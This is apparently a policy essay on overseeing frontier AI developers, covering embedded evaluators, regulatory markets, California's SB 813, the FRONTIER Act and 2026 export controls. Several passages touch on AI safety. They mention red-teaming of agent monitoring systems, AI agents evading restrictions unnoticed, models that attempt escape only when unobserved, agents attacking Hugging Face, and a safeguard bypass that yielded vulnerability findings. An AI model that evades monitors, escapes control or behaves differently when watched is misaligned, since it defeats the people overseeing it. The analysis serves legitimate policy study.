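| How long does it last? | As long as the bank operates | As long as Anthropic agrees | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo Research |

Unlike bank examiners, who can force a company to act but have to keep most of what they know secret, embedded evaluators can only tell the public what they find. Publicity may be enough to move a company that cares about its reputation, but one under financial pressure could ignore it.

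METR's first results under the arrangement came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff held about 15 interviews over 11 weeks, and the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A bank examiner with a comparable finding could have ordered management to respond by a set date.

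Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so to keep the information from helping other developers. In October it had promised to limit redactions to narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but for this assessment it could redact anything that wasn't public. The assessment began in August, which may explain the difference. METR could still tell readers about the redactions and which kinds of evidence they affected. These terms were better than those for an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked that review altogether, although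 it made no redactions.

The OpenAI agreements are more restrictive. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has to approve the individual assessors, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the most useful thing an embedded evaluator can study. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation behind the company, will receive the full report. Transluce can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused, and it isn't taking payment.

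Apollo Research has a team of six. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must also involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that such conversations reveal blind spots and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it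 falls well short of Altman's pledge.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is harsher and rejects the comparison with bank supervisors entirely. METR has about 35 employees, some of whom have close friends at AI companies, and it accepts free use of the companies' models. Gyges also traces some of its money to a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Above all, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR has since published an unwelcome finding, which suggests that these ties don't control its conclusions. It also announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments, so it could probably pay for its own use of the models. But the objection about Anthropic's power remains, because even completely honest evaluators may soften a report if they expect to lose access, and readers would have no way to tell. A legal right of access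 would remove that pressure, whether the evaluators worked for the government or for a government-licensed private verifier.

Evaluators who work inside several companies could also conduct horizontal examinations, as bank regulators do. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and later did the same at OpenAI with help from another organization. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. The security risk that Wills describes has also appeared on a small scale. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

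### How many supervisors AI would need

Carpenter and Ezell cite a figure of more than 60,000 bank examiners in the United States. That is close to the Labor Department's count of financial examiners, many of whom work for private companies, so the number of government bank examiners is probably much smaller. Government AI testing bodies have even fewer staff. Britain's AI Security Institute had a little over 100 technical staff in 2025, and CAISI had fewer. Both were set up to test models and do research, and neither had a legal right to examine a developer.

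The comparison overstates the shortage, because bank regulators supervise thousands of institutions. Even 60,000 examiners would be about seven for each of the more than 8,500 institutions that receive ratings. The largest banks get more attention, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight biggest. Assigning 20 people to each of five frontier developers would take 100 people, about as many technical staff as the British institute already had.

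Finding 100 people with the right skills would be harder than paying for 100 posts, since developers offer far higher salaries. Each team of 20 would also have to supervise a company whose thousands of employees and huge number of AI agents produce more records than the team could read, so supervisors would need AI to help search them. METR used the free access that Anthropic gave it mostly for data analysis, which is a sensible way to save time. But a government supervisor should be able to check the results with its own tools or another company's model, in case the model under review is unreliable or is hiding something.

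## Regulatory markets, in which government licenses private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that private companies hire the people who supervise AI developers, because governments can't match developers' salaries. In a *regulatory market*, the government decides what results it wants, licenses several private regulators to achieve them, and supervises those regulators. Each developer must buy oversight from one of them. Hadfield is a legal scholar. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later moved to Anthropic, both of which the scheme would regulate.

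The proposal partly responds to the imbalance between private and public research funding. In 2017 Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development, nearly three times the budget of the US National Science Foundation. If developers had to pay for oversight, investors would have a reason to fund better ways of providing it, and safety researchers could leave AI companies to start regulatory ones. Clark and Hadfield also wanted to avoid self-regulation, so governments would set the goals, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leave the choice of methods to private regulators.

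### From approving models to approving regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the example of a government that wants to keep frontier models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer, including those that publish their weights, must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group examines the companies that apply for licenses. Each applicant has to show that its testing justifies high confidence that a model doesn't make a biological attack easier. At first the experts would have to judge what "high confidence" means, but they could add firmer measures as they gained experience.

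In a regulatory market, government officials would approve the private regulators that test models, rather than the models themselves, and might never look at a particular model. A private regulator could still require each model to pass tests before release, since Clark and Hadfield would let it impose fines, require audits and revoke a developer's permission to operate.

Developers are supervised continuously because they need a regulator for as long as they stay in business. Clark and Hadfield think companies would share data more readily with a private regulator, under a contract, than with a government that might misuse it. Government officials audit the regulators and can suspend, restrict or revoke their licenses.

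The arrangement would save officials the most work in an industry with a thousand companies, because they would have to watch only five or ten regulators. There are so few frontier developers that officials might have as many regulators to supervise as developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition among regulators is hard to sustain where only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. A regulator with one or two clients could also hardly afford to lose one by being strict.

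### Why developers might choose the most lenient regulator

A developer choosing a regulator would probably prefer one that is cheap, quick and unlikely to find fault. In Clark and Hadfield's design, regulators compete on price and efficiency but not on safety, because each must achieve the government's required results to keep its license. But if officials can't tell whether a regulator is achieving those results, it can save money by testing less. It can then charge less and will find fewer problems, so it attracts clients from stricter rivals. Those rivals then have to relax their standards or lose business.

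Clark and Hadfield propose that the government revoke the license of a regulator that cuts corners. Suppose, for example, that thorough testing costs a regulator $5 million a year more than superficial testing, and its license is worth $20 million in future profits. Cutting corners is profitable unless the chance of losing the license that year is more than 25%. The chance would have to be higher if leniency also attracted new clients.

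Officials could compare accident rates for the self-driving cars that different regulators oversee. Biological attacks are too rare for this kind of comparison, so a regulator could test models badly for years without anyone noticing. Officials could instead test the regulator, for instance by checking whether it finds a dangerous ability hidden in a model they provide. Clark and Hadfield similarly suggest that officials try to break into the drone systems a regulator oversees. Competing regulators would also have a reason to report one that cheated. But the government would still need some of the technical experts whose scarcity motivated the proposal.

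AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers choose and pay the organizations that certify them, and recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. But it can't lose more than it has, so it has less reason to consider how far the damage from a catastrophe would exceed its funds. Officials could also assign a regulator to each developer. This would stop developers from shopping for regulators, but it would remove much of the competition that is supposed to make regulators improve.

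### How to pay private regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used a mathematical model to study what payments would make private regulators do their job well. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A thorough regulator has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax regulator catches none but earns one unit more profit. Companies see how thorough their regulator is before they decide whether to develop AI safely.

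In the main example, a company that skips safety measures works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% risk of disaster. If the regulator catches it, the company has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, regulators and companies tend to copy their most successful peers.

Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay regulators. A *bounty* rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A *vigilant* payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from one that misses an unsafe company. The table shows what a regulator gains or loses under the study's formulas when the payment is 1.2 units.

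| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant payment, thorough regulator | Vigilant payment, lax regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

With bounties, almost no regulator stays thorough in the long run. A thorough regulator deters companies from taking risks, so it has nobody to catch and earns no bounties. These numbers slightly disadvantage bounties, since a 60% chance of 1.2 units doesn't cover a cost of one unit even when every company is unsafe. But a larger bounty would have the same problem once companies learned to behave safely under a thorough regulator.

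Vigilant payments work better because a thorough regulator keeps its money when companies behave safely. If companies adjust their behavior to their regulator, a thorough regulator earns 0.2 units and a lax one earns nothing, so any payment above one unit is enough to favor thoroughness. Many regulators then become thorough in the cases that matter most, where companies would otherwise take risks that society doesn't want. But when companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a lax regulator has no unsafe behavior to miss and earns the full 1.2 units. Some regulators therefore stay lax, which eventually lets unsafe behavior return.

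Bova and colleagues also modeled a government regulator that was as good as the private ones at catching unsafe companies. Unlike the private regulators, it deterred all the unwanted risks, but it also punished companies for taking risks that society would have accepted. Private regulators mostly stopped investing where they couldn't change what companies did. Bova and colleagues therefore favor regulatory markets when officials don't know how large the risks are. They also found that overregulation is no longer an important concern once AI does enough harm to outsiders, so the case for private regulators over a public one is probably weakest for catastrophic risks.

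The model can't show whether developers would favor lenient regulators, because it assigns companies to regulators. It also assumes that the government can discover which unsafe companies a regulator missed. The 60% detection rate is another assumption, and nobody knows whether a real regulator could achieve it. The study is a good argument against bounties but only weak evidence that a regulatory market would work for frontier AI.

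### Precedents for delegated oversight

Clark and Hadfield examine four cases in which governments relied on private overseers, and two of the cases went badly. One involved credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the borrowers instead. Government rules kept banks and other institutions from buying bonds with poor ratings, so borrowers needed good ratings. The agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

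The US government had approved the credit rating agencies without properly overseeing their work, and a 2006 law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating their methods. Officials can't credibly threaten to withdraw an agency's approval because so many financial rules rely on the ratings. Clark and Hadfield also cite evidence that S&P recovered from an embarrassment over mistaken ratings by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors, the kind of behavior a regulatory market would have to prevent.

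The second failure concerns Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had let Boeing's own staff do much of the certification work. Before 2004, engineers on a manufacturer's payroll had reported directly to the FAA, but under the new system the manufacturer managed them. A 2015 government investigation found that one FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing staff working on the agency's behalf, and had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. Clark and Hadfield reply that an independent regulator wouldn't have a boss who wanted the plane approved quickly. However, the manufacturer would be the regulator's client and would still want quick approval.

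A program for auditing medical device manufacturers looks more promising. A manufacturer hires one approved private auditor, and Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all accept the auditor's report. Officials attend some audits to check the auditor's work. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. This suggests that manufacturers like dealing with a single auditor, but it doesn't show that patients are safer. The program is also a poor test of whether private regulators would invent better methods, because governments choose the standards that the auditors apply.

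England and Wales came closer to a full regulatory market under a 2007 law that put a Legal Services Board in charge of the bodies that regulate lawyers. Clark and Hadfield count nine approved regulators, but these hardly compete because each regulates a professional title, such as solicitor or barrister, and a lawyer would have to retrain to switch. Clark and Hadfield conclude that switching must be easy. But easy switching lets a developer leave a strict regulator for a lenient one, so it is useful only if officials can tell which regulators do good work.

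### California's SB 813

In 2025 California State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which would have offered developers legal protection as an incentive to use private regulators, without requiring them to do so. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would designate private regulators for three years at a time, based on their plans for auditing developers and dealing with dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each plan would also have to specify which updates to a model would require a new certificate. The regulators could then certify AI models and applications, and would have to decertify any that no longer met their requirements.

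Someone injured by a certified model would have had little chance of winning a lawsuit, because certification was an *affirmative defense*. It would have defeated the claim even if the developer had been careless, though not if the misconduct was intentional. The attorney general could revoke a private body's designation if a model it had certified did significant harm, but revocation would not have given the victims a remedy, because the model was certified when it injured them.

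The committee's analysis criticized this immunity for weakening developers' reasons to take care and making injured people absorb losses they hadn't caused. It also pointed out that applicants would audit their own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the private regulators. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the voluntary approach but urged caution about who would do the certifying. Opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and an association of lawyers who represent consumers.

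The committee nevertheless approved the bill 10–0, and legislators soon weakened the legal protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a May version that created a *rebuttable presumption* that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a January 2026 version in which a new state commission would designate the private bodies, now called *independent verification organizations* (IVOs). TechNet, an industry group, complained that this version lacked clear incentives.

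The final bill passed the Senate 37–0 and the Assembly 53–4, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) omits the commission and the legal shield. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. TechNet's complaint about incentives therefore also applies to the law.

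An IVO may take money from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. This keeps a developer from paying only for a favorable report, though the developer could still hire a different IVO the following year. The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation over problems such as conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and poor cybersecurity. The original bill also listed serious harm from a certified model as grounds, but the final version doesn't mention it. The agency can still consider conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence.

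Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need in order to comply with state AI law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California's standards might conflict with national and international standards that were still developing.

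California has adopted a system for approving private verifiers, but it does not set required safety results or make companies buy oversight, as a regulatory market would. Connecticut's 2026 pilot program gives companies more reason to participate. AI Frontiers reports that officials there may approve up to five independent verification organizations, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The federal FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers.

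## The FRONTIER Act and its licensed verifiers

California lets developers decide whether to hire a state-approved verifier, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed one. The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on June 4, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

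### From the June draft to the July bill

The draft combined rules for frontier developers with measures on cybersecurity, education, fraud and the workforce. It would also have blocked states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. This is called *preemption*, where federal law overrides state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace the frontier developer laws of three states.

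The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would turn the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers into national standards. In a statement quoted by Roll Call (2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because states could no longer respond to new harms as they appeared. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill.

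On July 23, while the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was in the news, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules separately as H.R. 9925, with Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam and Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin. Parshall (2026), in *Congress moves at tech pace*, compared the bill with the earlier draft for the Canary Institute for AI Policy. The bill cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and gave the Secretary of Commerce a new power to shut down a model in an emergency. It dropped the draft's protections for whistleblowers. It also narrowed the ban on state rules to three subjects but removed the ban's expiration date.

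### Which developers it covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer that started from a smaller model could still cross the threshold. The duties depend on the developer's revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years:

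| Tier | Revenue | Development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit, and report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

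Parshall puts about five companies in the top tier. A company has to exceed both amounts to enter a tier, and King points out that a research company with no revenue could spend well over $10 billion without needing a verifier. It would also fall outside the middle tier, so it wouldn't have to register or write a safety framework, however capable its model was. King would require a company to exceed only one of the amounts.

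A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill directs this official to consider more efficient algorithms, which would usually be a reason to lower the threshold. Parshall would let the official lower the threshold instead of raising it, and King would allow changes in either direction.

The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license the verifiers. Parshall notes that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and that the bill provides no money for the job. The Romney bill of 2024 provided for confirmation and funding.

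### No model would need approval

Under the July bill, no developer would need the government's approval to train or release a model. A large developer would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or deploying a frontier model. The statement, like the one New York will require, would identify only the company, its owners and its contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting it. The developer would also have to publish a report on each new model's intended uses and risk assessments, but could wait until the day of release to do so. Other bills of 2026, such as the SAFE AI Act, would let officials hold a model back.

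The July bill would also have barred states from imposing new requirements related to catastrophic risk that a developer obtain "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" before releasing a model.

The bill defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh this risk.

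The FDA applies a similar test to drugs, but it does so before a company can sell them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers would weigh the benefits and risks themselves when deciding on a release. This objection is serious because a developer collects much of the benefit, while most of the harm would fall on other people. The Act's test also sets no upper limit on risk. If a developer expected its model to cure several diseases, it could argue that even a substantial chance of a disaster was acceptable, and nobody has reliable numbers to prove it wrong.

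### How a verifier gets and loses its license

The government would license the verifiers instead of the models, as in Clark and Hadfield's regulatory markets. An applicant would give the Under Secretary a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and its staff's qualifications. To grant a license, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on the decision.

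The verifier would judge whether a developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally. The separate compliance auditor has the easier job of checking whether the developer follows its own framework. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

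The bill would give verifiers a legal right to see unredacted records and talk to staff, a right that METR and the other evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI don't have. A developer couldn't end outside scrutiny by withdrawing access. It could probably replace a strict verifier, though, because it chooses which one to hire and the bill sets no minimum term.

The developer would also pay the verifier. The bill bars compliance auditors from accepting payment that depends on the result or having a financial interest in the developer. It has no such rule for verifiers, and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations. This seems backwards, since a verifier's judgment about whether safeguards are adequate is harder for others to check than an auditor's findings on compliance.

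The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in an important way, or if it lost its independence. Obsolete methods and neglected duties would also be grounds for revocation. Verifying a model whose safeguards turn out to be inadequate would be another ground, unless the verifier had reported the problem, recommended a sufficient remedy and been ignored. This exception gives verifiers a reason to report problems in writing, though it may also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of.

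People harmed by a model could rarely sue its verifier, because they would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's willful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. The verifier's main worry would therefore be losing its license, but officials might hesitate to revoke one if only two or three verifiers existed. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence.

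### One developer's year

Suppose a very large developer renews its registration under this system in January. In February it releases a model and publishes the required report the same day. Every three months it sends the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from its internal use of AI.

On March 1 the company's verifier reports a serious problem. The company lets AI agents work on its own code, and its monitoring misses many of their attempts to get around restrictions. The verifier recommends cutting the agents' access until the company has repaired the monitoring. The company and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time.

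The company has until March 15 to tell the verifier what it will do. It answers that it will improve the monitoring but keep the agents running. The verifier has seven days to respond, and on March 22 it calls the plan inadequate. By March 31 the company must send the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the March 1 report.

The company might then do nothing more. It would face fines of up to $1 million a day for missing these deadlines or withholding records, but ignoring a recommendation isn't clearly on the list of violations that can lead to a fine. The Under Secretary's regulations are supposed to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", and perhaps a court would enforce them. Otherwise officials would have to rely on bad publicity, much as METR does at Anthropic.

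In June an update makes the agents much better at hacking, and the verifier decides that they pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. For example, the Secretary could stop the agents' work inside the company while customers keep using the public model. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to 10 years in prison.

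The first order lasts up to 45 days. If the company asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to show adequate evidence for the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. Courts can hear only constitutional challenges to the first order until the Secretary issues a final one, so a company could lose the use of a model for six weeks on a preliminary judgment.

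The word "imminent" may also limit the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. Read literally, this definition could let the Secretary use the power on any model that carries a material risk of catastrophe. However, the bill does not require the Secretary to act on the verifier's warning.

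In September, intruders reach the company's model weights. The company must report this within 72 hours even if nobody has been hurt, which New York's law doesn't always require. The July bill would not have required an incident report if the company had stopped the intruders just before they reached the weights.

Parshall objects that the officials who receive these reports couldn't demand documents or investigate. That is true for most developers, but for the very large ones, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment after an incident and ask for the evidence behind the verifier's findings.

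### Trahan's November revisions

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. The full text had not been published ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so important details were missing.

The government would assign evaluators to developers. This addresses the danger that a developer would pick the most lenient verifier, or replace one that had criticized it. It also reduces the competition that supporters liked. Fathom, the group that sponsored California's SB 813, had praised the July bill for licensing competing verifiers that could improve their methods. Verifiers might still compete if officials gave more work to the better ones, but officials would then have to judge the verifiers' quality well.

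The revised bill would also let officials issue corrective orders. Under the July version, they could do little between reading a bad report and declaring an emergency, and the imaginary company used that gap in March. With corrective orders, they could require the company to repair its monitoring before the danger became imminent. Bank regulators rely heavily on powers of this kind.

Developers would also have to report near misses. The July bill requires reports of stolen weights and loss of control, but a failed theft or an attempted escape can reveal the same weakness before anyone is harmed. Parshall had pointed to aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss are usually not punished and so have less reason to hide it. The definition of a near miss would have to be fairly narrow, because large companies constantly fend off attempted intrusions. Parshall also warns that a developer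 may report fewer escapes either because it has trained its model not to try or because the model tries only when nobody is watching.

The fourth change is a *floor*, a federal minimum that leaves more protective state laws in force. None of the four changes would require approval before release, though a state could presumably require it if its law counted as more protective.

### The dispute over state law

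The Senate had already rejected a broader ban in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The July bill was narrower. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, enforce general consumer law and set rules for their own purchases. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targeted. But "new" could also mean that the bill affected only later laws, and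 King's description of the bill fits that reading. A court might have had to decide whether the three laws survived.

Timing was also a problem, because the ban on state rules would have begun at once, while large developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks and register. The largest might not have needed a verifier until about 18 months after enactment, even if the Under Secretary had licensed the first one on the day the licensing rules were due. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for verifiers to take years to develop. It also worries that loose drafting could extend the ban to state laws protecting patients and consumers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

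Parshall adds that a court might strike down the federal disclosure duties but leave the ban on state rules in place, so no government could require disclosure. A federal floor would reduce this danger and the timing problem, since states could keep enforcing stricter rules.

Under a floor, courts would have to decide which laws are stricter. This is easy for incident reports, because the federal deadline is shorter than California's. It is harder when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. The revised bill would have to specify whether courts compare whole laws or single provisions.

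Industry groups have wanted a single set of national AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly in tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The figure depends on the association's own assumptions. It is also weak evidence about the July bill, which would have displaced only a few rules for frontier developers, while the association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 alone. Still, companies reasonably complain about having to send different reports on the same incident to several governments, and a federal minimum that states could exceed wouldn't end that.

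The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal move toward preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC's argument that no president or agency can erase state laws addresses executive action, but it doesn't help much against a bill, because Congress can override state law in areas the Constitution lets it regulate.

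### Support for the bill and its status in December 2026

Several critics of the June draft came to support the July bill. King reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, Bullock described the new version as the best AI safety bill ever introduced in any jurisdiction. The safety group Encode considered it a meaningful improvement with important issues left to settle. The consumer group Public Knowledge, quoted in the Office of Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*, called it the best proposal so far. King values the bill for leaving technical methods to specialists who can change them without a new law. Some supporters have an interest in the bill, such as Fathom, which had hoped to become a private regulator in California.

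The bill may lose some backers over the floor. When Peters cosponsored the July version, he praised it, in a statement released by the Office of Jay Obernolte, for setting uniform standards in place of a fifty-state patchwork.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam wanted a committee to add language on keeping models contained and vote on the bill in September. In early December, the full text of the revised bill was still pending.

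H.R. 9925 will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will hold the House majority in the next Congress. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, wants that Congress to take up the issue.

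## The White House's voluntary review and the export controls of 2026

Congress has not voted on the FRONTIER Act, but in June 2026 the Trump administration held back frontier models made by two companies without any new law, through export controls on Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

### A review that developers can decline

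The order grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump planned to sign an early draft on May 21 but canceled the ceremony because he worried the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that this draft would have required a 90-day review before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate models. The White House didn't publish the draft, so these details come from press reports.

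On June 2, Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gives several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model they are working on qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

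Under the order, the review takes place in the 30 days before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners" that the government helps to choose, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Press accounts often describe this period as the 30 days before public release, but the public might get the model later still. The review concerns only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

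The order gives officials no power to refuse a release. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal site Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute to support it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

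But section 3(c) limits only that section of the order. It doesn't affect the powers officials have under other laws, and the order gives nobody a right to sue over it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. According to The Edge Singapore, the letter required the company to get US permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

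Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the reasons. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

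Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding that the problem was minor. If its tests were right, the controls took Fable away from everyone but left other tools on the market that could do the same things. Officials may still have had reason to worry, because one successful bypass, even a harmless one, might have suggested that a worse one was possible. Anthropic says that Mythos finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards keep Fable's users from those abilities.

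Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, an automated filter that blocks risky requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the testers rated the old safeguards that highly, it is hard to tell how much the new classifier influenced the government's decision.

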